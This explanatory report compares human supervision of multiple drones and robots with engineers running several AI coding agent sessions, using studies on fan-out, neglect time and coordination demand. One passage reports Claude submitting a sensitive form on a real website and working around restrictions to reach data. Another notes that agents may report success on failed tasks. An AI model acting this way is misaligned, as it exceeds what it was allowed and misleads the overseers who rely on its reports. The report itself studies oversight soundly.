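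Data from Anthropic's own staff is more useful because it includes task outcomes. From August to December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so it could have mistaken some failures for successes.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. It did so more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it asks at the right moment, a session that might have gone off course waits for an answer instead, which is a much better outcome in the earlier table. Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments and ask unnecessary questions.

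### Failures that look like success

When a robot gets stuck, it stays at the same point on the map, so an operator who has looked away for a while can see at a glance that something is wrong and that the robot has been left alone too long. A coding agent that has misunderstood its task keeps editing files and running tests, and may finish by reporting success. The list of sessions then shows it under the same heading as an agent that did the task properly.

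A coding agent can fail in a similar way to a robot speeding into a dead end. The robot's operator can see the dead end on the map, but an engineer often has to read the code to find the equivalent problem.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily people miss such failures. In the study, 12 employees of a large technology company were given three tasks to run at the same time with a web-browsing agent. Excluding runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time, the participant and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe collections and ten of twelve comparisons of aquarium ticket prices. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three items added to the cart, but the cart held only two.

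The researchers later built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their final accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by saying that the agent's approach was reasonable. The groups were small and the tasks did not involve programming, but the results suggest that it is risky to judge a session by how sensible its messages sound.

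Code is easier to check than a shopping cart because engineers can test it automatically. But tests cover only what someone thought to check, and if the agent wrote them, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and trusted an agent's plan to show what the agent would do.

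A session can also go wrong because its information goes out of date, even if it makes no mistakes. *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human-Robot Coordination* (2025) simulates a rover that plans its path a certain distance ahead. The longer that distance, the longer the rover can travel before its plan goes out of date. The operator has to keep the rover's information current enough to prevent a breakdown without spending too much effort on coordination. A coding session in its own worktree has a similar limit. If a colleague changes the login system at minute 8, the session may spend the next 12 minutes building on the old version without showing any sign of a problem on its screen.

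Hidden failures also make it harder for people to learn how long they can look away. An operator who leaves a robot too long finds it stuck and returns sooner next time. But an engineer who leaves a session for 20 minutes and gets a success report learns that 20 minutes was fine. If the agent took a wrong turn at minute 6, the useful neglect time was 6 minutes and the potential fan-out was 2.2, not 5. The engineer may discover this during review, or weeks later when a customer complains.

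An unattended agent can also do things that an engineer can't undo by discarding the code it wrote. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data, although the cases found had minimal real-world impact.

An engineer can still estimate a session's real neglect time, but only by examining finished work. For a sample of sessions, they can find the first wrong decision in the log and measure how long after the prompt it came. The sample has to include sessions the agent reported as successful, so the engineer has to spend time reviewing work that looks fine. An engineer who examines only the visible failures will count every hidden failure as a good run and look away for too long.

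## How many vehicles one operator has managed

How many machines a person can handle depends on both how long each one can run alone and what the person has to do for it. Whetten and colleagues put the range in practice at from two or three people for one robot to one person for 12 to 16 robots.

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) divides an operator's work into three layers. Motion control keeps a drone in stable flight. Navigation gets it to the right place on time while avoiding threats. Mission management means choosing what the drone should do and judging what its sensors have found. The operator also has to check that the drone's systems are working properly, and tends to do so with whatever attention is left.

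An operator has to attend to the inner layers of control first, so a person who flies a drone by hand has little attention left for its route and even less for its camera. In every study that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared, a computer handled motion control, but the person's share of the other two layers varied.

A coding agent does the equivalent of the first layer and most of the second. It writes the code and chooses which files to open and which tests to run. The engineer mainly decides what to build and judges whether the result is right.

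### One drone or two, with a camera to watch

In *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (Wickens, Dixon and Chang, 2003), 36 student pilots each flew one mission with a single simulated drone and another with two. Each drone had its own screen, joystick and keypad. The pilot guided it to ten targets in turn, circled each one, zoomed in and answered a question about it, such as how many tanks stood beside a building. On each leg, the pilot also looked for a camouflaged bunker and watched four gauges for system failures.

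Twelve pilots worked without assistance. Another twelve heard instructions and failure alarms instead of reading them on the screen. The remaining twelve had an autopilot that flew the drone to the coordinates they typed in.

| Assistance | Bunkers found: one drone, two drones | Failures noticed: one, two | Seconds to notice a failure: one, two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57%, 40% | 85%, 73% | 7.2, 10.9 |
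| Sound | 45%, 28% | 92%, 98% | 3.6, 3.9 |
| Autopilot | 92%, 79% | 93%, 83% | 8.3, 11.2 |

The second drone had almost no effect on the main job. Pilots stayed on course equally well and took about as long to report on the ten main targets. But they did worse at things they had to notice for themselves. They found a smaller share of the bunkers with every kind of assistance, and without sound they were significantly slower to spot failures. They also asked to see or hear their instructions again far more often.

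An engineer could easily miss this kind of loss. They may supervise two coding sessions and get both features on time, but overlook a flaw they would have spotted if they were supervising only one.

Two drones still found more bunkers in total. With the autopilot, one drone found about 9 of its 10 bunkers, while two found about 16 of 20. Two drones are clearly better if missing a bunker does no harm, but they may be worse if a missed bunker can shoot down the next aircraft.

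The autopilot also made more difference than the number of drones. Pilots with two self-flying drones found 79% of the bunkers, compared with 57% for those who flew a single drone by hand. This was partly because the autopilot flew straight over every bunker, while some bunkers never appeared on screen when pilots wandered off course.

Two drones can be too many when the operator has to deal with emergencies or other aircraft. *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations*, from the US Naval Postgraduate School, reports that five of six operators violated airspace when they managed more than one ScanEagle drone. Operators also misdiagnosed some errors and missed others.

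### Four to six vehicles that find their own way

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper gave operators up to four simulated drones with more automation. According to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, Ruff's team compared management by exception, in which the automation acts unless the operator vetoes it, with management by consent, in which it waits for the operator's approval. Operators performed best, understood the situation best and trusted the system most with management by consent. When the automation was less reliable, their trust fell as the number of drones went up.

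So more automation made people worse at managing four drones, although across studies, operators with more automation managed more vehicles. One likely reason is that four drones produce few enough requests for a person to consider each one properly. Each extra vehicle adds approvals until the operator has no time for anything else, and manual approval in a coding agent has the same weakness.

Dunlap tested people with four, six and eight combat drones that proposed their own targets and routes. The operator could accept a plan, reject it or submit another. In one experiment, the proposals were usually correct, and people became so used to accepting them that they destroyed more things that were not targets. The final design limited each operator to four drones.

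The robots in the maze experiment by Crandall and Cummings planned their own paths, but a person had to choose their destinations and identify each object they found. The number of objects collected levelled off at six robots. Teams of six or eight collected only about three more objects in eight minutes than teams of two, although the larger teams reached objects deeper in the maze, which took more work.

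People with larger robot teams lost more robots. They were also less likely to help the robot that most needed it, according to a computer model of the best choice.

*A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall and Cummings, 2008) reports a larger study with 64 people, the same kind of maze and several versions of the software. In the basic version, results were again best with four to six vehicles and seemed to decline with eight.

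Someone with eight vehicles could have avoided that decline by leaving two parked outside the maze and using only six. Some people did this, but many did not, and on average they sent more than six into the maze in the first minute. Near the end they again started more trips than they could finish, and in the last minute they rushed to redirect the vehicles to the exits, often too late.

People in the maze study took on too many vehicles, even though they had practised, could see every vehicle on a map and knew exactly when time would run out. This may be the most useful finding for engineers, who can open another agent session whenever they like.

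### Eight or more vehicles that only need a target

The highest counts come from weapons that need almost no human guidance. The missiles in Cummings and Guerlain's experiment, described earlier, flew and navigated by themselves. Operators only had to choose which missile to redirect to each urgent target and answer messages.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues put the limit in this experiment at 12 missiles, while Chen and colleagues put it at 16. Performance was significantly worse with 16, so 12 is the better figure for how many missiles a person could manage without a clear decline. Chen and colleagues also note that people short of time often sent a missile that would do the job but was not the best one available.

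Lewis, Polvichai and co-workers concluded that one person could control eight munitions that search a wide area for targets. The operator set only high-level goals, while the munitions found targets and coordinated to select which one would attack. No real system could do this when Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reviewed the work in 2007.

One operator can manage more than 100 vehicles if a single command moves the whole swarm, as in Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, but the operator then no longer handles each vehicle individually.

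The next table puts the experiments in rough order of how much the person did for each vehicle.

| Experiment | What the person did for each vehicle | Vehicles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wickens and colleagues | Steered it or entered coordinates, searched its camera picture, watched its gauges | 1 or 2 | More missed targets with 2 |
| Crandall and Cummings | Chose destinations, adjusted routes, identified objects | 2, 4, 6 or 8 | Best with 4 to 6, more losses from 6 |
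| Ruff and colleagues | Approved or vetoed the computer's solutions | Up to 4 | Managed 4, with less trust if automation was unreliable |
| Dunlap | Accepted, rejected or replaced its plan | 4, 6 or 8 | Final design limited to 4 |
| Cummings and Guerlain | Chose a missile for each urgent target | 8, 12 or 16 | Clear decline with 16 |
| Lewis, Polvichai and co-workers | Set high-level goals | Up to 8 | Managed 8 |

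### Why the numbers vary so much

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues found that operators generally managed more vehicles when navigation and mission management were both more automated. In studies where both were partly automated, operators mostly managed about four or five vehicles. In studies where they managed eight or more, there was much more automation, particularly in navigation.

This pattern is rough and based on only nine conditions. The reviewers judged the level of automation themselves, from studies that other researchers had designed for different purposes. In most studies, an expert observer decided whether the operators' performance was acceptable, so the standard may have differed between studies.

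The highest number in a study also depends on how many vehicles the researchers provided. Wickens and colleagues gave each person at most two drones, and Ruff and colleagues at most four. People coped with those numbers and might have coped with more. The maze and missile experiments are better evidence of a limit, because they included enough vehicles for performance to level off or fall.

The pace of events also matters. Cummings and co-workers found that operators of combat drones did well under a low workload whichever software they used, but did worse under a high one. In Olsen and Wood's maze races, fan-out ranged from below 1 to about 9 with the same controls, because the robots and mazes differed.

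Even the number of people who operate one drone can be ambiguous. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues say the Shadow, a US Army reconnaissance drone, has a crew of two. Wickens and colleagues describe a team of four: one person to fly it, one to run the camera, an outside pilot for take-off and landing, and a mission commander. The counts can both be right if the count of two includes only the people needed during the flight.

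### The most vehicles and the best number of vehicles

The number of vehicles one person can manage can mean either the most they can keep running or the number that gives the best result. *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) points out that the fan-out formulas estimate only the first. The formulas require each vehicle's performance to stay above an acceptable level, but they include no measure of how well the whole mission goes.

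Cummings and co-workers addressed the second question by adding up the costs of a mission. An operator with too few drones misses targets, but extra drones add running costs and sit idle while the operator is busy elsewhere, so the total cost is lowest somewhere in between. For an attack on air defences, they predicted that the best number was between two and four drones, and that performance would get significantly worse beyond about five.

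The best team size therefore depends on how heavily a lost robot counts against the objects collected. The maze experiments gave one point for each object collected and took one away for each robot lost, and teams of four to six robots scored best. If each lost robot had taken away ten points, the extra losses in larger teams would have outweighed the extra objects, and a smaller team would have scored best. If losses had not counted, six or more robots would have been fine.

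An engineer can ask the same question about an extra session. Suppose that each week, running five sessions instead of three adds ten finished tasks but also lets one more serious bug reach customers. That may be a good trade for an internal dashboard but a bad one for a payment system, even if the engineer can keep five sessions running in both cases.

### Spare capacity

If the best number of vehicles is lower than the most a person can manage, the person has time left over. Whetten and colleagues studied whether that time is useful in itself. In their experiment, part of which appeared earlier, 16 people worked alone and 32 worked in pairs, with either six bomb-finding robots or those six plus eight minesweepers.

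In the harder version, with 14 robots, people in pairs answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander and reported 27% less time pressure than people working alone. In both versions, each member of a pair kept over 35% fewer robots in use than a person working alone. The researchers took this as a sign that people in pairs had spare capacity.

The experiment doesn't show that the spare capacity produced better searches. People working alone cleared an average of 28 mines, while those in pairs cleared about 15 each. Whetten and colleagues' explanation is that most mines were near the entrances to buildings, and once those were gone, the rest were harder to find and mattered less. That is plausible, but it means the pairs had little chance to show whether spare capacity could improve their searches.

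The researchers then used a computer simulation to find out how much an operator's spare time could improve the robots' performance. An operator at full fan-out reaches each robot just as its performance hits the minimum, raises its performance to the level where the robot can be left alone, and moves on. With fewer robots, the operator can return before performance has fallen that far and raise it higher.

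In the simulation, one operator could manage at most ten robots, but total performance was highest with five. Two operators with five robots each also did better than one with ten, even after a 20% deduction for communication.

Much of this result comes from the simulation's assumptions. With the researchers' settings, a robot in a fully loaded team never gets above a tenth of its best possible performance, so extra attention can improve it a great deal. The model also leaves out operator mistakes and any loss from switching between robots. Whetten and colleagues say that the best amount of spare capacity depends on their assumptions, so engineers can't treat "run half as many as you can" as a rule.

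The general idea is still sound where extra attention improves the work. An engineer with time to spare can read a plan before the agent starts, or ask for a simpler version of a change that already works. The idea also agrees with the evidence that operators perform worse above about 70% utilization. For routine jobs that either pass or fail, such as clearing a compiler warning, extra attention improves little, so a fuller schedule does less harm.

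### Why a staffing ratio is not a fan-out

Drone delivery companies have reason to want one person to operate many drones. *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), from a group of universities called ASSURE that does research for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), examined what that would require. When the report appeared, the FAA's general rule for small commercial drones prohibited one person from operating several at once.

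ASSURE's planning case is a hypothetical research scenario in which one supervisor oversees up to 100 delivery drones. The drones are all alike, fly themselves and do independent tasks. The scenario assumes predictable weather, reliable communications and surroundings that seldom change. To test it, the researchers wrote 38 variations in which something unexpected happens and another ten in which something distracts the supervisor.

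They could not get the answer from earlier experiments. They reviewed about 100 papers and found no field studies of missions like the ones planned. The studies covered groups of two to 20 vehicles, mostly in simulations with unrealistic flight, and very few measured safety, such as collisions or lost drones.

A ratio of 100 drones to one supervisor is also different from a fan-out of 100. Suppose each drone calls for help once every ten hours on average, and each call takes three minutes. The usual formula gives a fan-out of 600/3 + 1, or 201. A supervisor of 100 drones would spend an average of half of each hour on calls. But if a storm makes 30 drones call at the same moment, the last one waits almost an hour and a half. A company has to allow for such surges when it chooses its ratio, and the drones need a safe way to wait.

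Sharing the calls changes the picture again. A robotaxi company with ten remote assistants on duty for 1,000 cars would also have a ratio of 100 to 1, although no assistant would be supervising a particular 100 cars. Whoever was free would take the next call. With the same invented figures and calls that come at random, queueing theory gives very different waits:

| | Calls that have to wait | Average wait over all calls |
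|---|---|---|
| One assistant, 100 vehicles | 1 in 2 | 3 minutes |
| Ten assistants sharing 1,000 vehicles | About 1 in 28 | About 1 second |

The assistants are busy half the time in both cases. The group does better because its members rarely all have a call at once.

Engineers can't easily share their sessions in this way. A remote assistant can probably tell from the cameras why a car has stopped, but a colleague who takes over an agent's question about old user accounts first has to learn what the project is for and what the engineer has already decided. An engineer supervising their own sessions is therefore much closer to the single assistant.

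Fan-out also assumes that each machine needs the person regularly. When vehicles rarely request help, the staffing ratio mostly reflects how seldom they need it. If the drones in the example requested help half as often, the same supervisor could cover 200 without working harder or faster. A vehicle that completes its trip without requesting help needs no further attention, but an engineer still has to judge the code from a coding session that raised no questions.

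### Which numbers fit coding sessions

The maze robots of Crandall and Cummings are the closest match to ordinary coding sessions. They navigated on their own once they had a goal, worked on independent tasks and needed a person to examine what they had found before they could finish. The self-flying drones in Wickens and colleagues' experiment are similar in that a person had to inspect a picture and report on it. People handled four to six of the maze robots well. They also handled two of the drones, but missed some targets as a result.

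Even these counts are too high for substantial coding work, because carefully reviewing several hundred changed lines takes far longer than the 20 seconds or so that pilots took to inspect and report on a bunker. The way performance changed as operators managed more vehicles carries over better. The main output held up or levelled off while missed problems and losses increased, and people started more work than they could finish.

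The counts of 12 missiles, eight munitions and 100 delivery drones are poor targets for ordinary coding work, because those operators chose goals or dealt with exceptions and did not have to check what each vehicle had made. The missile count could be a fair comparison for a batch of small, identical jobs that automated tests can fully check, such as replacing an outdated function name in a dozen places, because the engineer only has to start the jobs and deal with the few that fail.

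## Tasks that depend on each other and commands given to groups

Most of the experiments so far used vehicles with independent tasks, but coding sessions often affect one another. If one session changes how a program stores accounts while another builds the page that displays them, someone has to keep the two consistent. By contrast, an engineer can write a single instruction for twelve agents with little more effort than it takes to instruct one.

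### Three ways that effort can grow

Michael Lewis, a robotics researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, classifies such cases by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, use a notation from computer science that describes how much longer a program takes as its input grows:

- **O(1), constant effort.** One command steers the whole group. An operator who draws a search area on a map does the same work for 5 robots as for 50.
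- **O(n), proportional effort.** The operator serves each robot separately, for example by checking whether it has found a victim. Ten robots take twice as much effort as five.
- **O(>n), faster than proportional.** The operator coordinates the robots by hand. If two robots push a box from its corners, a push from one turns the box, the other has to straighten it, and then the first needs attention again.

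The fan-out equation describes the second class, which in coding means separate tickets (written requests for a change) that affect separate files. An instruction to replace an outdated function name in twelve places belongs to the first class if one agent can pass it on to the others. Tasks that edit the same file or need each other's output can fall into the third.

Dependencies can multiply quickly because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of sessions. Three sessions form 3 pairs, eight form 28, and n form n(n − 1)/2. Suppose each session needs five minutes of attention, and each pair of sessions that could affect each other needs another two minutes of checking for agreement.

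| Sessions | Pairs | One command for all | Separate tasks | Every pair needs checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 5 | 10 | 5 minutes | 25 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 8 | 28 | 5 minutes | 40 minutes | 96 minutes |

Few projects have as many dependencies between tasks as the last column represents. If two of the eight sessions work on each of four unrelated parts of the program, only four pairs need checking, and the total falls from 96 minutes to 48.

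Surfing Complexity's *The coming coordination calamity* uses climate simulations on supercomputers to argue that coordination takes a lot of effort. These simulations divide the Earth into a grid, and processors exchange data at the boundaries between their areas. The essay predicts that engineers will spend more time coordinating agents, on top of the coordination they already do with colleagues, but it offers no measurements. The example also shows why dividing the work well helps, since most areas of the grid don't touch each other and so don't need to exchange data directly.

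### Measuring coordination demand

Wang, Wang and Lewis (2008), in *Assessing cooperation in human control of heterogeneous robots*, extended the neglect-time model to robots that depend on each other. Their measure, coordination demand (CD), is the share of a robot's neglect time that the operator has to spend on other robots to keep them in step with it:

CD = OT/NT

Occupied time (OT) is the time spent on that synchronizing. CD is 0 for an independent robot and 1 when the operator has no free time. If a coding session runs alone for 20 minutes but the engineer spends 8 of them keeping a related session consistent with it, CD is 0.4. The remaining 12 minutes are enough for two five-minute interactions with unrelated sessions, instead of the four that would fit in 20 minutes.

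Researchers tested the measure with 14 people who used two simulated robots to push a box down a hallway. People who steered the robots directly did none of the matching task they had been given for spare moments, so CD was 1. People who could give both robots a series of waypoints had time left over. Two different robots took significantly more attention than two identical ones, because the different robots pushed unequally.

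In a second experiment, 19 people searched a damaged building with six robots. Three "explorers" had laser scanners that drew the map, and three "inspectors" had cameras. An operator could mark a victim only if an inspector found them in an area an explorer had already mapped. In one condition, each explorer automatically followed its own inspector. This significantly reduced the inspectors' coordination demand and the total time people spent controlling the robots. People also found slightly more victims than when they coordinated the same short-range robots themselves, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

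Coordination demand otherwise did not show the expected relationship with the number of victims found, apparently because choosing where to search mattered more. Some people also had low coordination demand scores because they ignored some of their robots, which takes no coordination. An engineer who never checks whether the work from two sessions is consistent would get a low score too.

Automatic pairing suggests giving two closely linked coding tasks, such as a new database field and the form that fills it in, to one session. The agent then has to keep them consistent. The engineer loses some parallel work but no longer has to carry information between sessions.

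### Merge conflicts and changes that fail together

When two sessions have edited the same file in separate worktrees, Git can combine their changes automatically if they are in different parts of the file. But if one session changed a login timeout from 30 minutes to 60 and the other changed the same line to 15, Git reports a merge conflict and marks the place, and a person or an agent has to decide which value is right.

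Conflicts become much more likely as an engineer adds sessions. Suppose any two sessions have a 5% chance of conflicting, independent of every other pair. The chance of at least one conflict is 14% with three sessions and 76% with eight. If the eight work in pairs on four unrelated parts of the codebase, the chance drops to 19%.

Git reports merge conflicts, but two changes can also merge cleanly and still break the program. Say an online shop stores its prices in dollars. One session changes them to cents and updates all the existing code. Another session, working from the old version, adds a voucher that subtracts 5 from the price. Each change passes its tests, and they affect different files, so git combines them without reporting a conflict, and customers get five cents off instead of five dollars.

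Rerunning all the tests on the combined program catches this mistake only if the voucher's test uses a real price from the shop. If the test supplies its own price of 20 and expects 15, it will keep passing. The engineer, or an agent that can see both changes, has to notice that the agents in the two sessions made different assumptions about what a price means.

The safest time to deal with this is before the sessions start. An engineer who knows that the prices are about to change can finish that task first, or tell both sessions to use cents. It is also easier to find which combination caused a failure if the engineer merges one change at a time, then updates and retests the remaining sessions after each merge. But this takes time, and eight sessions that finish together may have to go through it one by one.

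### One person and a swarm of about 100 vehicles

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested group commands under demanding field conditions in its OFFSET programme. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) is a study of one team at the final exercise in November 2021. Small drones and ground robots searched an army training town for printed tags that stood for enemies, explosives and useful information.

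One person, the swarm commander, directed the vehicles through a virtual reality headset and could not see any of them directly. The team had written a mission plan in advance, and the commander started each phase by pressing a virtual button. For anything else, the commander used ready-made "tactics", such as surveying the outside of a building. The commander only had to choose the building, because software called the dispatcher could select suitable vehicles nearby. The vehicles planned their own routes, and a drone with a low battery could request a replacement. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it.

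The commander could also give orders to particular vehicles, but this took longer. Most of the work took about the same effort however many drones responded, since choosing a building takes about as long for four drones as for ten.

The researchers estimated the commander's workload from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Every five seconds, software combined these into a score out of 100, and it counted 60 or more as overload. Of the 12,181 usable scores, 3.2% reached that level, or about half an hour in 17 hours. Adams says the peaks typically lasted three to five minutes and came in very stressful situations, such as a day of high winds. Workload rose while the commander prepared a play and dropped once it was under way. Starting a phase of the mission plan made no visible difference, because the team had already done the planning.

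Adams and colleagues answer their title's question with a plain yes. The evidence supports a narrower answer:

- There were only two commanders, who took turns. Both had helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years.
- The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers filled in visual workload with an average from a model of a different task. Watching the swarm was a large part of the job, so this is a serious gap.
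- On the main days of data collection, the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles, and simulated ones made up the rest. In the largest deployment, with 140 real vehicles, the two commanders shared the work.
- Other people prepared the vehicles, changed batteries and watched for safety problems. The workload scores also leave out the effort of writing the mission plan.

The programme's other team reached a similar scale at the same exercise. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) reports that one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. Together, the two projects are good evidence that a trained person can direct a very large group through high-level commands.

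The OFFSET missions are weaker evidence for running 100 coding agents, because many of the vehicles were interchangeable and a mission could succeed even when simulated enemies disabled large numbers of them. But if twelve agents each change one part of a payment system, all twelve changes have to work.

### Agents that supervise other agents

An engineer can command a group of coding agents through an orchestrating agent. The engineer describes the desired result to this agent, which divides the work among subagents, collects their reports and tells the engineer how it went. Each subagent has its own task and its own record of the conversation.

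*The Code Agent Orchestra* (Osmani, 2026) demonstrates this with a small program for storing bookmarks. The orchestrating agent assigns the database to one subagent and the rules for checking user input to another. Each writes a short report when it finishes. A third subagent reads both reports and builds the part that connects everything, so it can't start until the other two are done.

Some tools handle these dependencies themselves. In the Claude Code feature that Osmani describes, the agents share a task list showing which jobs must wait for others, and they can message each other directly. In another demonstration, the agent that builds a search function sends the one designing the search page an exact description of the results it will return. The tool also locks files so two agents can't edit the same one at once. Locking wouldn't have prevented the voucher mistake, which involved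 different files, but a message about the change to cents might have.

The engineer talks only to the orchestrating agent instead of holding several conversations. That agent takes over much of the coordination, and the engineer's effort depends more on how often it needs help than on how many subagents it runs. For larger jobs, Osmani also recommends adding a layer of "feature leads", which divide their part of the work among specialists without passing the details up to the top agent.

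Osmani says parallel work triples throughput and calls three to five agents the "sweet spot". These are a practitioner's estimates from a talk built around demonstrations. The bookmark program shows why the gain can be smaller. If each of its three tasks took 20 minutes, one agent would need 60 minutes. Three agents would need 40, or 1.5 times the speed, because the last task has to wait.

There is better evidence on the shared instruction file that every agent reads when it starts. Osmani cites research by Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich, who found that files written by a language model reduced success rates by about 3% on average and raised running costs by more than 20%. Files written by developers improved success rates by about 4%. The differences in success are small, but they suggest that engineers should write the shared instructions themselves, particularly since a mistake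 in them reaches every agent.

Osmani also notes that an unreliable test is a nuisance for one developer but can stop forty agents at once. An orchestrating agent can send the engineer one question about it instead of forty, if it detects that all forty agents have the same problem.

### What the operator gives up

Commanding machines as a group saves effort because the operator doesn't have to deal with each one, but it also makes it harder to know what each one is doing. Wang, Lewis and Chien measured both effects in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*. Thirty pairs of people searched a simulated building for victims with 24 robots. Half of the pairs chose the robots' routes, while the other half had robots that planned their own routes and shared their plans to avoid searching the same places.

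| | People chose routes | Robots chose routes |
|---|---|---|
| Victims found | 12.3 | 15.9 |
| Area explored | 639 square metres | 730 square metres |
| Victims who passed a camera unmarked | 43 | 70 |
| Time from selecting a robot to marking a victim | 19 seconds | 31 seconds |

The self-directed robots covered more ground, which seems to explain why people using them found more victims. People who had to choose routes never moved about four of their 24 robots. But people with self-directed robots took longer to work out where a robot was when they turned to it, and they failed to mark many more of the victims that appeared on camera. Part of that increase probably came from having more robots moving, which brought more victims into view.

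Operators may also feel less involved. In *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel and Pinciroli, 2019), 14 pairs of students directed eight real robots that moved objects into place. In one version, the first person could only say where an object should go, and the second could only steer individual robots. The first person had less to do and felt more out of the loop. When both could use either kind of control, the first person was more engaged but had a higher workload. The two people also did different parts of the job in the first version, so the type of control may not explain the whole difference.

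Group commands can also limit what an operator can order, because designers usually fix a swarm's possible behaviours in advance, as Sycara and Lewis point out. Coding agents are much less limited in this way, because an engineer can describe almost any task in words. It is harder for the engineer to know what each agent did with the instruction. Similarly, operators of larger teams in Perkins's experiments were less able to observe individual robots.

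Summary displays can reduce workload, but operators often still need access to individual robots to diagnose faults, according to *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's experiments, people watched a moving swarm and had to report the colour of a drone that disappeared. They were less accurate when the swarm had just grown by eight or more drones than when they had already been watching a swarm of the new size. This was a simple test of attention with 18 people, but subagents may be similarly hard to follow when an orchestrating agent suddenly starts eight of them.

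Giving the command is also only part of the work. *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) notes that analysing information accounts for 77% of the human effort in operations with Predator drones. Even a perfect group command would not reduce that effort. Similarly, an engineer who sends one instruction to twelve subagents still has twelve changes to review.

Software can reduce this part by choosing what to show first. Sycara describes a display that replaced live video from several robots with a queue of still images, starting with those that showed the most new ground. The first ten images covered 70% of the area, and people made fewer errors and found no fewer victims. An orchestrating agent could similarly show one typical example from twelve near-identical changes, then every change that differed from it. The engineer would still need to be able to open the others,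 in case the agent had misjudged which ones were alike.

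## What studies of engineers running parallel sessions found

Researchers have only recently begun to study engineers who run several coding sessions at once. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study, reports interviews with 14 people who did this regularly, followed by a test of a supervision tool with 16 people. The researchers, from Microsoft Research and Columbia University, recruited all the participants from one company.

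### Three sessions at a time

Seven of the 14 people interviewed in June 2026 were PhD interns, and the rest were engineers, senior researchers and managers. Eight said they typically ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. Their highest number ever ranged from three to eight, except for one person who had used a cloud service to assign small, isolated issues to 20 sessions.

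Even engineers chosen for their experience with parallel sessions estimated that they spent only 45% of their coding time using them, compared with 49% using a single session and 6% working without AI.

The engineers usually started a second session because they were waiting for the first. One person with five or six sessions running was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or trying to redirect it. In terms of the fan-out equation, that person had almost no free time left.

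All 14 interviewees described drawbacks to running parallel sessions. One could not remember what they had told Copilot in another window, and a second sometimes missed alerts when absorbed in one session. The researchers looked for people who regularly worked this way, so the interviews leave out anyone who had tried parallel sessions and given up.

Long and colleagues grouped the interviewees' habits into five practices, whose initials spell PILOT:

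- Planning: They broke large goals into small tasks and often chose one main task to watch closely. They also gave each agent the relevant files, constraints and success criteria.
- Isolating: Eleven of the 14 divided the work so that agents would not touch each other's output. One had found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another.
- Logging: Seven kept text files of decisions and results, to reread later and to give to the next session.
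- Observing: Ten arranged their screens so that they could see every active session at a glance, although small windows made details easy to miss.
- Triaging: They looked for sessions that had finished, asked a question, hit an error or taken unusually long. They most often missed the questions and errors, which needed an immediate response.

In many vehicle experiments, the researchers gave operators separate targets and a map showing every vehicle, whereas engineers have to separate the tasks and arrange the display themselves.

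### An experiment with a supervision dashboard

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to support these practices. Its planning screen identifies tasks that depend on each other or change the same file, then suggests which agent should do each task. A logger records each session and writes summaries. A dashboard shows which tasks are finished, running or next, and a task blinks if its agent asks a question, hits an error or goes quiet. The engineer still answers questions and inspects results in the usual terminal.

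In August 2026, 16 employees each worked for up to 20 minutes with the tool and up to 20 minutes without it. Fifteen rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced with parallel coding. They built parts of a dating app in one period and parts of a shopping app in the other. The researchers varied the order of the periods and which app was built with the tool. Each app had six tickets: two that changed the same file, two where one depended on the other, and two that were independent.

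Without ParallelPilot, people used GitHub Copilot. They could open several sessions, create worktrees and take notes.

| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most sessions running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
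| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

All the differences in the table except the last two are statistically significant. Tickets per minute rose by 63%, while the peak number of sessions rose by 41%, so the extra sessions probably don't explain the whole gain. People may also have avoided conflicting work and left finished agents idle for less time.

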